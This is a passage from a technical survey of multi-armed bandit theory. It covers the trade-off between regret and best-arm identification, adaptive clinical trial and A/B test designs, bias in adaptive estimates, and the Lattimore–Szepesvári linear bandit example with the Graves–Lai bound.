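Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces both regret and the number of samples, so up to that point a learner that earns more also finds the best option sooner. Beyond 0.5, regret keeps falling but the number of samples rises. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 1,637 more samples and reduces regret by 41 units, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes another 20,700 samples and reduces regret by less than 5 units.

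Writing the same condition in terms of the expected pulls of the two arms shows why the samples grow so fast:

1/N₁ + 1/N₂ ≤ Δ² / (2 log(1/δ))

The left side is the variance of the difference between the two observed averages, if we treat the pull counts as fixed. In the example, this variance must be at most 1/230. Even if the learner knew the better arm's mean exactly, it would still need 230 pulls of the worse arm, which would give a regret of 46. With 240 pulls of the worse arm, the learner needs about 5,700 of the better one, and with 231 it needs about 72,000.

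*Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) proves that policies indexed by β trace the Pareto frontier between the length of an experiment and its regret. To leading order, no other method can finish sooner than these policies without more regret. The best point on the frontier depends on how the experimenter weighs time against lost reward.

### Identification with the least regret

Yang, Tan and Jin (2026), in *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret*, study the end of this frontier where only regret counts. They prove that any learner with an error rate of at most δ in every environment satisfies

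regret ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ) · Σₐ Δₐ / KL(arm a, best mean)

where the sum runs over the worse arms. The proof uses only rivals that leave the best arm unchanged, so all the evidence has to come from pulls that cost reward. The sum, which they call the hardness parameter, is 10 in the two-arm example, so the minimum regret at δ = 1% is 45.

This is also the constant that multiplies log n in the Lai–Robbins bound. Yang and colleagues leave a full explanation of the coincidence to future work, but the proofs suggest a reason. Both use a rival environment in which the mean of one worse arm is raised to just above the best mean. A consistent learner can neglect that arm in the rival environment with probability only about 1/n, so 1/n has the same role in the Lai–Robbins argument as δ has here.

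The second theorem shows that if a learner's regret attains this bound as δ goes to zero, its number of samples must grow faster than any fixed multiple of log(1/δ). With two Gaussian arms, this follows from the formulas above, because minimizing regret requires β to approach 1, which makes 1/(1 − β) grow without limit. In general, a learner with minimal regret pulls each worse arm just often enough to rule out the rivals in which only that arm changes. To rule out rivals that also lower the best arm's mean a little, without pulling the worse arms more, the learner must know the best arm's mean almost perfectly.

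Running a regret-minimising algorithm until the best option is clear can take many samples. Yang and colleagues consider KL-UCB, a version of UCB that builds its margins from the KL divergence. It pulls a worse arm only about log t times in t rounds, up to a constant, so it needs on the order of 1/δ samples to collect log(1/δ) units of evidence. At an error rate of one in a million, that is on the order of a million samples, while a fixed β of 0.9 would need about 7,700 in the running example.

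Their own algorithm, Double KL-UCB, computes two upper confidence bounds for each arm. The arm with the highest value of the first bound is the leader. The second bound has wider margins that depend on δ, and the algorithm uses it to pick a challenger from the remaining arms. It then pulls the leader with probability

β(δ) = 1 − min{ 1/log log(1/δ), 1/2 }

and otherwise the challenger. It stops when a lower confidence bound for the leader exceeds the challenger's upper bound. Yang and colleagues prove that it keeps the error rate below δ and that its regret attains the lower bound as δ goes to zero. The number of samples grows more slowly than log(1/δ) · (log log(1/δ))², so the sample cost of minimal regret is only slightly above order log(1/δ).

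However, practical error rates are very far from this limit. At δ = 1%, the formula gives β(δ) = 1/2, the equal split that minimises samples for two Gaussian arms. β(δ) rises above 1/2 only when δ is below about 0.06%, and it reaches 0.9 only when δ is around 10⁻⁹⁵⁶⁶.

Yang and colleagues ran simulations comparing Double KL-UCB with Track-and-Stop and Top-Two Thompson Sampling, another identification method, on a five-arm and a two-arm problem. Double KL-UCB often had lower regret and used more samples, but at the larger values of δ the original version did not consistently outperform the others. A version that multiplies log log(1/δ) by 5 did better at those values. This modified version pulls the leader with probability 0.87 at δ = 1%.

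With Gaussian arms, equal sampling has at most twice the minimum regret, but the ratio can be larger for other reward distributions. For two arms with success rates of 1 − μ and μ, equal sampling still minimises the number of samples, but Yang and colleagues show that the ratio of its regret to the minimum grows without limit as μ approaches zero. At success rates of 99% and 1%, one of the problems they simulated, the ratio is 3.5. Both regrets are small in this case because it takes few pulls to identify the better arm. At δ = 1%, the leading-order regret is 3.5 for equal sampling, compared with a minimum of 1.

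Yang and colleagues also ask what happens if the learner accepts regret within a fixed factor of the minimum, but do not answer the question. For two Gaussian arms, the formulas suggest that order log(1/δ) samples are enough. Giving the better arm a share β of the samples leads to 1/β times the minimum regret, so a learner that accepts 11% more regret than the minimum can use β = 0.9 and finish in 2,558 samples.

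### An earlier way to tune the balance

*Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification* (Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues, 2018) introduced UCBα, which Zhong and colleagues used for comparison. UCBα gives each arm a confidence interval around its average reward. The interval's half-width, ε, shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the arm has been pulled. The learner pulls the arm with the highest average plus αε, and stops when the ordinary intervals, without the factor α, no longer overlap.

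If α is 1, sampling and stopping use the same intervals. The learner then keeps the two upper limits level, so nothing guarantees that the intervals will separate within any bounded time. If α is very large, the margins dominate and the learner always pulls the less-sampled arm, so it samples both arms equally. For values in between, two conditions hold when the learner stops. The upper limits are level, so Δ = α(ε₂ − ε₁), and the intervals have just separated, so Δ = ε₁ + ε₂. The better arm has therefore had about ((α + 1)/(α − 1))² times as many pulls as the worse one. At α = 2 this is nine times as many, or β = 0.9.

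The method is somewhat inefficient because it stops only when two separate intervals no longer overlap, instead of testing the difference between the averages. At a ratio of nine to one, this takes about 1.6 times as much data. For β = 0.9, that would raise the number of samples from 2,558 to about 4,100 and the regret from 51 to about 82.

Degenne and colleagues prove much weaker bounds. At α = 2 in this example, these guarantee only that regret stays below about 415 and that the method takes fewer than about 20,700 samples. All are upper bounds, so they cannot show that any other method does worse. In simulations with a gap of 1, small values of α gave lower regret but later decisions than equal sampling, as the theory suggests.

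### Testing first and committing afterwards

Many companies show two website layouts equally often until one is clearly better, then show the winner for the rest of the month. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) calculates the regret of this approach over T rounds, for two Gaussian arms with an unknown gap Δ. The company has to keep the chance of committing to the wrong layout near 1/T, since such a mistake would add Δ to the regret in nearly every remaining round. Setting δ = 1/T and β = 1/2 in the regret formula gives 4 log T/Δ. A learner that never commits, such as UCB, can achieve 2 log T/Δ. Over 10,000 rounds with a gap of 0.2, the two formulas give 184 and 92.

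They prove that no strategy of alternating equally and then committing can avoid this factor of two. The factor remains even when the learner knows the gap, since the best constant is then 1 for committing and 1/2 for a fully sequential method. A fixed-length test has a constant of 4 when the gap is known, so most of the company's possible saving comes from stopping when the data allow it.

The result depends on sampling both arms equally during the test phase. If the test phase could use any sampling rule, UCB would formally count as a test-then-commit strategy whose test never ends. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore defend the assumption by arguing that equal sampling is the best way to identify the better of two such arms.

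The penalty also takes time to appear. In their simulations with a gap of 0.2, testing first performed very well on short horizons and fell behind only when T was much larger than 250. The relative penalty also shrinks as the number of arms, k, grows. If all the worse arms are equally bad, their bound for testing with Track-and-Stop is 1 + 1/√(k − 1) times the Lai–Robbins value, which is 2 times for two arms and 1.33 times for ten.

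*Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) removes the factor of two for very long horizons by adding a second round of testing. The learner samples all arms briefly, plays the apparent winner for a while, and then tests the other arms against the winner's average. By then it knows this average precisely, so the second test benefits from a β close to 1. In the version for many arms, the apparent winner gets about (log T)² pulls, and each other arm gets at most about that many. At a gap of 0.2, a worse arm needs roughly 50 log T pulls, so this limit is high enough only if T exceeds about 5 × 10²¹.

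A learner can achieve the lowest long-run regret and still commit to one arm at some point. *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification* (2023) examines how early it can do so, again for two Gaussian arms. If the learner knows the gap Δ in advance, on the order of log T rounds are enough. The regret target here is 2 log T/Δ, four times the lowest regret possible when the gap is known, so this learner can incur extra regret and still meet the target. For learners that do not know the gap, the paper leaves open whether a regret-optimal method can commit within order (log T)^1.5 rounds.

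### More feedback in each round

These trade-offs depend on each round consisting of one pull and one reward. In dueling bandits, the learner picks two arms and sees only which one wins. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, study a form of regret that counts a round only if neither arm is the best one. The learner can then keep testing its current favourite against other arms, and it incurs no regret if the favourite is the best arm. For a fixed gap and error rate, the number of samples their method needs for identification and its total regret are both on the order of the number of arms.

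Extra measurements can also help. In *Beyond the Lower Bound*, Xue, Wan and colleagues (2025) consider several objectives in strict order of priority, where each pull gives one reward per objective. Their second algorithm uses all the rewards to discard arms. Its guarantees for samples and regret can be better than the single-objective lower bounds, because an arm that is hard to reject on the main objective may be easy to reject on another.

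### Fixed budgets and fixed confidence

A learner with a fixed budget does not have to know how reliable its answer is. In the two-arm example, 541 pulls divided equally are enough for a 1% chance of error, but the learner cannot tell that its error rate is 1% because it does not know the gap Δ, and a smaller gap would make the error rate higher. To guarantee 1% whatever the gap, it needs at least 901 pulls on average. As the error rate δ shrinks, the ratio between the two settings' requirements approaches 1, since both need 8/Δ² · log(1/δ) pulls to leading order.

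The comparison is harder with more arms. For small δ, the characteristic time determines how many samples fixed-confidence identification needs, but *Open Problem* (2023) lists optimal fixed-budget identification as unsolved. Researchers had already found environments where a fixed-budget learner needs more samples than a fixed-confidence learner, by a logarithmic factor.

*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the disadvantage is never much larger than this, even when the arms' means have some known structure. The proof converts any suitable fixed-confidence algorithm into a fixed-budget one, called FC2FB. FC2FB divides its budget into equal stages and first runs the original algorithm with an extremely strict error rate. If that run does not stop within its stage, FC2FB abandons it and tries again with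 a looser rate. It returns the answer from the first run that stops. If the original algorithm needs about A · log(1/δ) samples, FC2FB needs the same number up to logarithmic factors, without knowing A.

Those factors matter in small problems. With A = 200, two arms and a budget of 10,000 pulls, the bound on FC2FB's error probability is above 1 and therefore uninformative, although sampling the arms equally has an error probability of only 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Balagopalan and colleagues do not claim that their error rate is the best possible for a fixed budget. Their method is more useful in structured problems, such as those where each arm's mean is a linear function of known features, because it improves on existing fixed-budget guarantees there by building on better fixed-confidence algorithms. The comparison covers only samples and errors, and does not bound FC2FB's regret.

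## Clinical trials and A/B tests that end in deployment

The standard design for a clinical trial, the randomised controlled trial, assigns patients to treatments at random in fixed and usually equal proportions. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* points out that, with K treatments, an average of (K − 1)/K of the patients do not receive the most effective one. Response-adaptive randomisation shifts the proportions towards the treatment that looks better as results come in. More patients then benefit, but fewer receive the other treatment, so the trial measures that treatment's effect less precisely. Companies face a similar choice in A/B tests, where they show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users before releasing one version.

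Donald Berry, a statistician who has treated trials as bandit problems since his 1971 dissertation, gives the ethical case for adapting trials in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (2025). He argues that assigning patients by a roll of the die may be reasonable for the first few, but not once some therapies are visibly doing worse. Trialists avoided facing this problem by blinding themselves to the outcomes, which he also considers unethical. He recalls that clinical researchers strongly disagreed with him.

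### Patients helped and power lost

Villar, Bowden and Wason measured in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) both how reliably a trial identifies the better treatment and how well its patients do. They simulated a trial of 148 patients in which the control treatment works 30% of the time and the new one 50%. At this size, equal randomisation has a power of about 80% (the chance of detecting the difference), with a false-positive rate of 5%.

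One adaptive trial design gives each new patient the treatment with the highest Gittins index. A treatment's index is the success rate at which a fully understood alternative would be equally attractive, given what the planner could learn from the uncertain treatment. If each later patient counts 1% less than the one before, an untested treatment with an expected success rate of 50% has an index of 0.87. The extra 0.37 is the value of learning, which shrinks as results accumulate.

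| Design | Share on the better treatment | Successes (at most 74) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50% | 59.2 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 69% | 64.9 | 80% |
| UCB | 72% | 66.0 | 80% |
| Highest current estimate | 78% | 67.8 | 23% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 | 36% |

Thompson sampling and UCB helped six or seven more patients with almost no loss of power. (Their false-positive rates were 6.6% and 6.2%, which makes their power look slightly better than it is.) The Gittins design helped 11 more patients but lost more than half the power. It left an average of only 19 patients on the control treatment. A standard test with groups fixed in advance at 19 and 129 patients would have about 54% power, so the small control group explains much of the loss but not all of it.

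Despite its low power, the Gittins design nearly always moved patients to the better treatment. It abandoned that treatment in only 0.35% of trials. With equal groups of 74, the better treatment would have the lower observed success rate about 0.6% of the time. However, the Gittins design usually did not produce enough evidence to convince a sceptic that the treatment was better. Always using the treatment with the highest current estimate had even lower power and abandoned the better treatment in 17% of trials.

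With more treatments, adapting can improve both the number of successes and the power. Villar and colleagues also simulated 423 patients and four treatments, only one of which was better than the control. Compared with equal randomisation, Thompson sampling raised successes from 148 to 172 and power from 81% to 88%. Equal randomisation assigns half the patients to two treatments that are no better than the control, while Thompson sampling moves many of them to the best treatment and keeps the control group at a similar size. The Gittins design reached 198 successes, but its power was 43%. Reserving one patient in four for the control and using the Gittins index only for the rest removed most of this conflict, lowering successes to 182 but raising power to 92.5%.

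The index designs also face practical objections. Each patient's outcome has to arrive before the next patient enrols, which is realistic only when outcomes are fast or recruitment is slow. The rules are deterministic, so a sponsor who can predict the next assignment could choose which patient to enrol. If the mix of patients changes during the trial, a treatment given mostly to later patients may look better or worse for that reason alone. Villar and Jacko add that exact distributions and large-sample theory for the tests are often missing.

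### Counting the patients who come after the trial

The table counts successes only among the 148 patients in the trial, although the main purpose of a trial is to improve the treatment of later patients. If later patients get the new treatment only when the trial finds a significant benefit, each of them loses an average of 0.445 × 0.2, or 0.089, successes because of the Gittins design's lower power. With more than about 124 later patients, this loss outweighs the 11 successes gained in the trial. For Thompson sampling, the break-even point is roughly 2,000 later patients, although the simulation estimates such a small difference in power only roughly. If doctors instead adopted whichever treatment the design favoured, later patients would lose almost nothing under the Gittins design.

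In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Theodore Colton proposed models of trials that count everybody. The patient horizon, N, is the number of people who will receive one of the treatments, either during the trial or after it. If a trial gives each of two treatments to m patients and everyone else then gets the apparent winner, the total regret is

regret = Δ · m + Δ · (N − 2m) · P(wrong choice)

A larger trial increases the first term and reduces the second. The next table gives the best trial size for the two-arm Gaussian example with Δ = 0.2, assuming the planner knows the size of the gap but not which arm is better.

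| Patient horizon N | Patients in the trial | Chance of a wrong choice | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 7.9% | 33 |
| 10,000 | 560 | 0.9% | 73 |
| 100 million | 2,270 | 1 in a million | 246 |

For a common disease, a very accurate trial uses a tiny share of the patients. For a rare disease, the same accuracy would harm patients in the trial more than it could help the few treated afterward. *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* therefore argues that when a trial includes a substantial share of all patients, the priority should be to treat those patients well. A conventional power target of 80% does not account for the total number of patients.

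Villar and colleagues simulated such a case with 80 patients and four treatments, whose success rates ranged from 30% to 60%. Equal randomisation produced 36 successes with a power of only 30%. The Whittle index, a version of the Gittins index that accounts for how many patients remain, produced 42.7 successes with a power of 10%. Under this rule, learning loses value as the trial proceeds. In a 180-patient trial, a treatment with no data has an index of 0.86 when 80 patients remain, 0.81 when 40 remain and 0.5, its expected success rate, for the last patient.

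If every patient counts equally, accuracy matters only through its effect on later treatment, so total regret is the only measure that matters. The 2021 talk *Multi-armed Bandit Problems in Clinical Research and Practice* states the goal as treating patients as effectively as possible, both during and after the trial. However, planners can only guess the number of patients, N, because a better treatment may arrive at any time. A doctor may also refuse to give the health of future patients the same weight as that of a current patient.

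### Putting a price on the length of the experiment

If total regret were all that mattered, a learner would never need to commit to one arm. In practice, organisations do want to finish, because an adaptive experiment takes staff and infrastructure. Chao Qin and Daniel Russo include this in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* by charging a price c for each person in the experiment:

cost = c · E[length of experiment] + regret over all n people

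The experimenter can stop at any time and give one arm to everyone who remains. In the two-arm example, a penalty of c = 0.01 means that extending the experiment by 20 people is as bad as giving one person the worse arm.

As in the test of two website layouts, the population size n determines the error rate δ, so the experimenter does not have to choose it. A good policy keeps δ near 1/n. Qin and Russo prove that the lowest achievable cost grows only as log n, and they give the constant that multiplies log n.

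The price c then determines the exploitation rate β. Each pull of the better arm costs c and each pull of the worse arm costs c + Δ. Combining these prices with the number of samples needed at each β gives a total cost proportional to

(c + Δ)/β + c/(1 − β)

which is smallest when β/(1 − β) = √((c + Δ)/c). With c = 0.01 and Δ = 0.2, the ratio is √21, or 4.58, so β is about 0.82. The table shows the leading-order results for a population of one million.

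| β | People in the experiment | Regret | Cost at c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,760 | 276 | 304 |
| 0.821 | 4,700 | 168 | 215 |
| 0.9 | 7,680 | 154 | 230 |
| 0.99 | 69,800 | 140 | 837 |

The objective changes little near its minimum. Using β = 0.9 instead of the optimal 0.82 raises it by only 7%, so a rough estimate of c is enough. Cutting c to 0.001 raises the best β to 0.93, while raising c to 1 lowers it to 0.52. The model includes the two classical problems as extreme cases. The best allocation approaches the equal split that identifies the better arm fastest when c is very large, and the Lai–Robbins allocation when c is near zero.

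### Information balance and top-two Thompson sampling

With more than two arms, the experimenter also has to divide the remaining share, 1 − β, among the worse arms. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation 1, Qin and Russo show that the best shares wₐ make the quantity

Δₐ² / (1/β + 1/wₐ)

equal for all the worse arms. They call this condition information balance, because it makes the evidence against every worse arm grow at the same rate. Garivier and Kaufmann had found the same balance for the fastest identification. The new result is that it holds whatever the price of experimenting, which affects only β.

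Their main example has six arms with average rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. At β = 0.7, information balance gives 21.9% of the samples to the second-best arm, 4.4% to the third, and 1.9%, 1.1% and 0.7% to the other three.

Top-two Thompson sampling finds these shares without solving any equations. It runs ordinary Thompson sampling to draw a leader, then repeats the draw until it gets a different arm, the challenger. It pulls the leader with probability β and the challenger otherwise. An arm with a lot of evidence against it rarely becomes the challenger, so the samples go to the other arms until the evidence against them catches up. Ordinary Thompson sampling always pulls the leader (β = 1), so it gathers evidence slowly.

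The experimenter can also adjust the coin's bias to c automatically. The leader and the challenger are then each chosen with probability inversely proportional to the product of the arm's share of past pulls and its estimated cost. With two arms, the squared ratio of their shares converges to (c + Δ)/c, the optimal value derived above.

Qin and Russo simulated the six-arm problem with a population of 100 million. They compared top-two Thompson sampling with epsilon-greedy, which usually plays the arm with the highest average and otherwise picks an arm at random. Top-two sampling led to much shorter experiments and far less regret. The leading-order formulas give a rough idea of the difference. At β = 0.7, an experiment that gives each worse arm an equal 6% of the samples needs about 16,700 people and has a regret of 3,000. With information balance, it needs 5,500 people and has a regret of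 487.

Reducing β from 0.99 to 0.7 shortens the balanced experiment from about 136,000 people to 5,500 and raises regret only from 422 to 487. Qin and Russo prove that, for any number of Gaussian arms, a suitable policy with a fixed β of at least 1/3 runs at most 1/(1 − β) times as long as the shortest possible experiment and has at most 1/β times the lowest possible regret. At β = 1/2, both length and regret are therefore at most twice their minimums.

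All these results describe very large populations. Qin and Russo warn against applying them when the population is small, experimenting is expensive or the arms are almost indistinguishable, because it may then be better to deploy an arm quickly without being sure it is the best. In the two-arm example with 1,000 people, the leading-order formula for equal sampling gives an experiment of 1,382 people, more than the whole population, while the patient-horizon calculation gave 200. Even with 100 million people, the stopping threshold used in Qin and Russo's proofs is more than three times log n in the six-arm problem, so an experiment that used it would be much longer than the formulas predict.

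### Measuring every effect

Choosing the best arm takes much less data than measuring how good every arm is. In the balanced six-arm experiment, only about 37 people receive the worst arm. That is enough to rule out an arm whose average is one unit below the best, but the standard error of its estimated average is 0.16, compared with 0.016 for the best arm. Measuring the other five arms as precisely as the best one would raise regret from 487 to about 11,600.

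The extra precision can be useful. A health service, for example, may need to know the size of each effect to decide whether a treatment is worth its price. In *Trading off Rewards and Errors in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2017), Erraqabi, Lazaric and colleagues consider educational games, whose designers want general knowledge about teaching strategies but will lose players who have a bad experience. They score a learner by w times its average reward minus (1 − w) times its average estimation error, with the error multiplied by √n, where n is the number of pulls. For two arms with averages of 1 and 2 and equal noise, the best learner gives the better arm half the pulls at w = 0, about 69% at w = 0.5 and 91% at w = 0.9.

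Optimism does not work well for this combined score. When w is small, an optimistic algorithm uses the lowest estimate of each arm's variability that the data allow. It then pulls the arms whose variability it has underestimated too rarely to correct those estimates. Erraqabi and colleagues' algorithm, ForcingBalance, avoids this with forced pulls like those in Track-and-Stop.

Simchi-Levi and Wang prove a general limit in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* (2025). If the gap is not close to zero, then in the worst case

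estimation error × √regret ≥ constant

The proof, in Simchi-Levi and Wang's online appendix, compares two environments in which the worse arm's average differs by 2φ. If the learner cannot tell the environments apart from its data, its estimate of the gap between the arms must be wrong by at least φ in one of them. The evidence for telling them apart is proportional to φ² times the number of pulls of the worse arm, and that number equals the regret divided by the gap Δ. A learner with regret R therefore cannot reliably detect a shift of order √(Δ/R) in the worse arm's average.

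In the running example, a regret of 92 corresponds to 460 pulls of the worse arm. Even if the learner knew the better arm's average exactly, the standard error of the estimated gap would be 0.047, almost a quarter of the gap itself. Halving the standard error would take four times the regret. Low-regret learners reduce it very slowly because their regret grows only as log n. Going from 10,000 rounds to 100,000 reduces the standard error from 0.047 to 0.042, although the chance of naming the wrong arm as better falls by a factor of 16.

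Simchi-Levi and Wang also give a design that reaches the limit up to logarithmic factors. Once an arm looks clearly worse, the design pulls it only with a probability that shrinks as t^−α. Regret grows roughly as n^(1−α), and the error bound shrinks as n^(−(1−α)/2). At α = 0, the error bound falls as fast as in a randomised trial, but regret is proportional to n. At α = 1, regret is logarithmic, but the error bound no longer improves with n. Simchi-Levi and Wang extend the approach to trials that can update only between a few batches of patients, so each outcome need not arrive before the next assignment.

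In their simulations, a larger α reduced regret and made the final estimates more variable, while a randomised trial gave the most precise estimates. The main test had a gap of 1.6 between arms, and each arm's rewards varied over a range of only 0.4, so choosing the better arm was very easy. The test confirms the direction of the trade-off but gives little idea of its size in a difficult trial.

*Beyond ATE* (2025) studies experiments that estimate effects for different kinds of people. It finds a minimum regret, beyond which giving up more accuracy does not lower regret further, so a sensible design should stop giving up accuracy at that point. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) describes a similar frontier between regret and accuracy for experiments that choose combinations of arms, and gives algorithms that reach it.

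Adapting the allocation can also make estimates more precise when precision is the goal. *Optimal Adaptive Experimental Design for Estimating Treatment Effect* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2024) shows that an experimenter with two treatments needs an adaptive design to get close to the best possible accuracy, because the more variable treatment should receive more patients and the experimenter has to learn which one that is. If the standard deviations are 3 and 1, a 75:25 split needs 20% fewer patients than an equal split for the same precision. In the paper's numerical tests, two or three updates were enough to approach the best accuracy.

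### Bias and confidence intervals

Adaptive allocation also distorts the observed averages. Suppose that an arm succeeds half the time, and a learner pulls it a second time only if the first pull succeeds. The observed success rate is 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is 0.375 rather than 0.5. The estimate is too low on average because the learner stops after a failure, when another pull could raise the average, but continues after a success, when another pull could lower it.

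This bias is largest for the worse arm, so it exaggerates the difference between treatments. In a two-treatment trial simulated by Villar and colleagues, the estimated success rates under the Gittins design averaged 22.8% and 49.6%, when the true rates were 30% and 50%. The new treatment's apparent benefit was therefore 27 percentage points instead of 20.

One way to remove the bias is to divide each reward by the learner's probability of choosing that arm, as Simchi-Levi and Wang do. But rewards from rarely chosen arms then get very large weights, which makes the estimate erratic. Another approach is to change the learner so that ordinary averages and confidence intervals become reliable in long experiments.

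*Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (Yan and Zhong, 2026) takes this second approach. Ordinary confidence intervals are valid in the long run if the algorithm is stable, meaning that the number of pulls of each arm settles close to a predictable value. Thompson sampling can lack this stability when two arms are equally good. Its chance of pulling arm 1 next depends on the difference between the observed averages divided by the standard error of that difference. With tied arms, this ratio keeps fluctuating by about one unit however much data the learner has, and a value of 1 gives arm 1 an 84% chance of the next pull. Random errors in the averages therefore also determine how many pulls each arm gets. This matters for trials because a tie is the null hypothesis when testing whether a new treatment is better than the control.

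Yan and Zhong prove that either of two changes restores stability for any fixed number of arms. One multiplies the variance of the random draws by a factor that grows slowly with the length of the experiment. The other adds a bonus to arms with few pulls, as UCB does. With either change, tied best arms end up with equal shares of the pulls, and the usual 95% interval covers the truth 95% of the time in the long run.

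In theory, the extra regret can be small, because the inflation factor may grow as slowly as the experimenter likes. But the value they use in their simulations, (1 + log log T)², is already 10.4 at 10,000 rounds. In the two-arm example, their long-run formula then gives about 3,600 pulls of the worse arm instead of 460. Regret rose less in their simulations, which used six arms with three tied for best, and coverage came close to 95%. With smaller factors, regret was lower but coverage could fall below that level. *Design Experiments to Compare Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2026) reports that Chen and Lu (2026) proved a lower bound on the trade-off between worst-case regret and the variability of pull counts.

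## An informative action that never pays

In most of the problems so far, pulling one arm revealed nothing about the others. In a structured bandit, the rewards of different actions depend on shared unknown quantities, so the outcome of one action is also evidence about others. For example, patients' responses to a high dose of a drug give some indication of how a medium dose would work. The best way to learn about a promising action may then be to try a different one, even one the learner already knows is bad.

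In a linear bandit, the simplest structured problem, each action is a known list of numbers, such as (x₁, x₂), and the environment is an unknown list of the same length, (θ₁, θ₂). The action's average reward is x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂, and rewards again have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) describes a linear bandit with only three actions where both optimism and Thompson sampling have far more regret than necessary.

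### Three actions and one unknown number

In this version of their example, the true environment is (1, 0) and ε is small, say 0.01. The learner knows each action's coordinates but not its average reward.

| Action | Coordinates | Average reward | Loss per play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Probe | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Runner-up | (1 − ε, 2ε) | 1 − ε | ε |

A learner with low regret plays the best action in nearly every round, so it soon knows θ₁ almost exactly and remains uncertain only about θ₂. With θ₁ = 1, the runner-up's average reward is 1 − ε + 2εθ₂, which exceeds 1 if θ₂ is above ½. The probe's average reward is θ₂, so the probe is the best action only if θ₂ is above 1. The hardest rival environment to rule out therefore has θ₂ at ½, where the runner-up has the same average reward as the best action.

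In that rival, the probe's average is ½ instead of 0, so each play of the probe yields (½)²/2 = 1/8 of a unit of evidence. The runner-up's average changes only by ε, so a play of it yields ε²/2. By the same argument as for the Lai–Robbins bound, a consistent learner needs about log n units over n rounds. It can collect them in two ways:

probe: 8 log n plays, regret 8 log n

runner-up: (2/ε²) log n plays, regret (2/ε) log n

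At ε = 0.01, the learner's regret is 8 per unit of log n if it uses the probe and 200 if it uses the runner-up. Over a million rounds, it can play the probe 111 times for a regret of 111, or the runner-up about 276,000 times for a regret of about 2,760.

The number of probe plays does not depend on ε. The best action and the runner-up differ in average reward by ε(θ₁ − 2θ₂), so the learner only has to find out whether θ₁ − 2θ₂ is positive. Its true value is 1, which is easy to detect with direct measurements of θ₂. The probe provides these, whereas the runner-up's reward contains θ₂ multiplied by 2ε, with the same amount of noise.

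The probe is just as useful when the only goal is identification. The characteristic time of this problem is 18, with two thirds of the samples going to the probe. At an error rate of 1%, the leading-order formula gives 83 samples with the probe and about 368,000 without it.

The question is not worth settling in a short run. With ε = 0.01, a learner that played the runner-up in every round would lose less than 8 log n in total until about round 7,100.

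### Why optimism and Thompson sampling stop too soon

An optimistic learner first plays the probe because θ₂ could plausibly be above 1. After N plays, the margin around the learner's estimate of θ₂ is about √(2 log n / N). The estimate is close to 0, so after 2 log n plays the highest plausible reward of the probe has fallen to 1. The best action's reward is also about 1, so the learner stops playing the probe.

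But any value of θ₂ up to 1 is still plausible, and the runner-up is better than the best action if θ₂ is above ½. The learner has collected only a quarter of the evidence it needs. It gets the rest by playing the runner-up, whose highest plausible reward is still slightly above 1. This takes (1.5/ε²) log n plays and adds (1.5/ε) log n to the regret.

Thompson sampling fails in a similar way. Suppose the learner has played the probe 28 times, which is 2 log n for a million rounds, and its estimate of θ₂ is 0. The learner then draws a value of θ₂ from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√28, or 0.19. It plays the probe if the draw is above 1, which happens about 6 times in 100 million, and the runner-up if the draw is between ½ and 1, which happens about 4 times in 1,000.

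The next table compares these methods with the alternatives at ε = 0.01. All figures are leading-order values, to be multiplied by log n.

| Method | Plays of the probe | Plays of the runner-up | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect all the evidence from the probe | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Optimism or Thompson sampling | 2 | 15,000 | 152 |
| Collect all the evidence from the runner-up | 0 | 20,000 | 200 |
| UCB that treats the actions as unrelated | 2 | 20,000 | 202 |

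The probe adds 8 units of regret per unit of evidence, and the runner-up adds 200. Choosing the runner-up looks sensible each time because it loses only 0.01, while the probe loses 1. But the learner chooses it so many times that its total regret is 19 times as high.

Wider margins would not help, because they would make the learner play the probe more often but raise the amount of evidence it requires about the runner-up in the same proportion. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove a general version of the result, for any consistent optimistic method whose set of plausible environments lies within an ellipse of the usual kind. They use a runner-up with coordinates (1 − ε, 8cε), where c is the constant that sets the ellipse's size. The learner then plays the probe at most about 4c log n times, but it would need 128c² log n plays to learn enough about the runner-up. Its regret is at least of order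 (1/ε) log n, while the best possible is 128c² log n, so the ratio grows without bound as ε shrinks. They give a shorter, informal argument for Thompson sampling.

Worst-case guarantees hide this weakness, because both methods are close to optimal in the hardest environment for a given number of rounds.

### The Graves–Lai bound

The right number of plays for each action is the solution of an optimisation problem. Let α(x) · log n be the number of times the learner plays action x, and let Δ(x) be that action's gap. For a linear bandit with Gaussian noise, the problem is to choose numbers α(x) ≥ 0 that

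minimise Σₓ α(x) · Δ(x)

subject to ½ · Σₓ α(x) · (average reward of x in θ − average reward of x in ν)² ≥ 1 for every rival ν

where a rival is any environment in which a different action is best. The smallest achievable value, c*, gives the bound: in the long run, every consistent learner has a regret of at least c* · log n. Todd Graves and Tze Leung Lai published it in 1997, in a more general form that covers problems where actions also change the learner's situation. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, trace the idea to earlier work by Rajeev Agrawal and colleagues on finite sets of environments, and remark that much of the later literature seems to have overlooked these papers.

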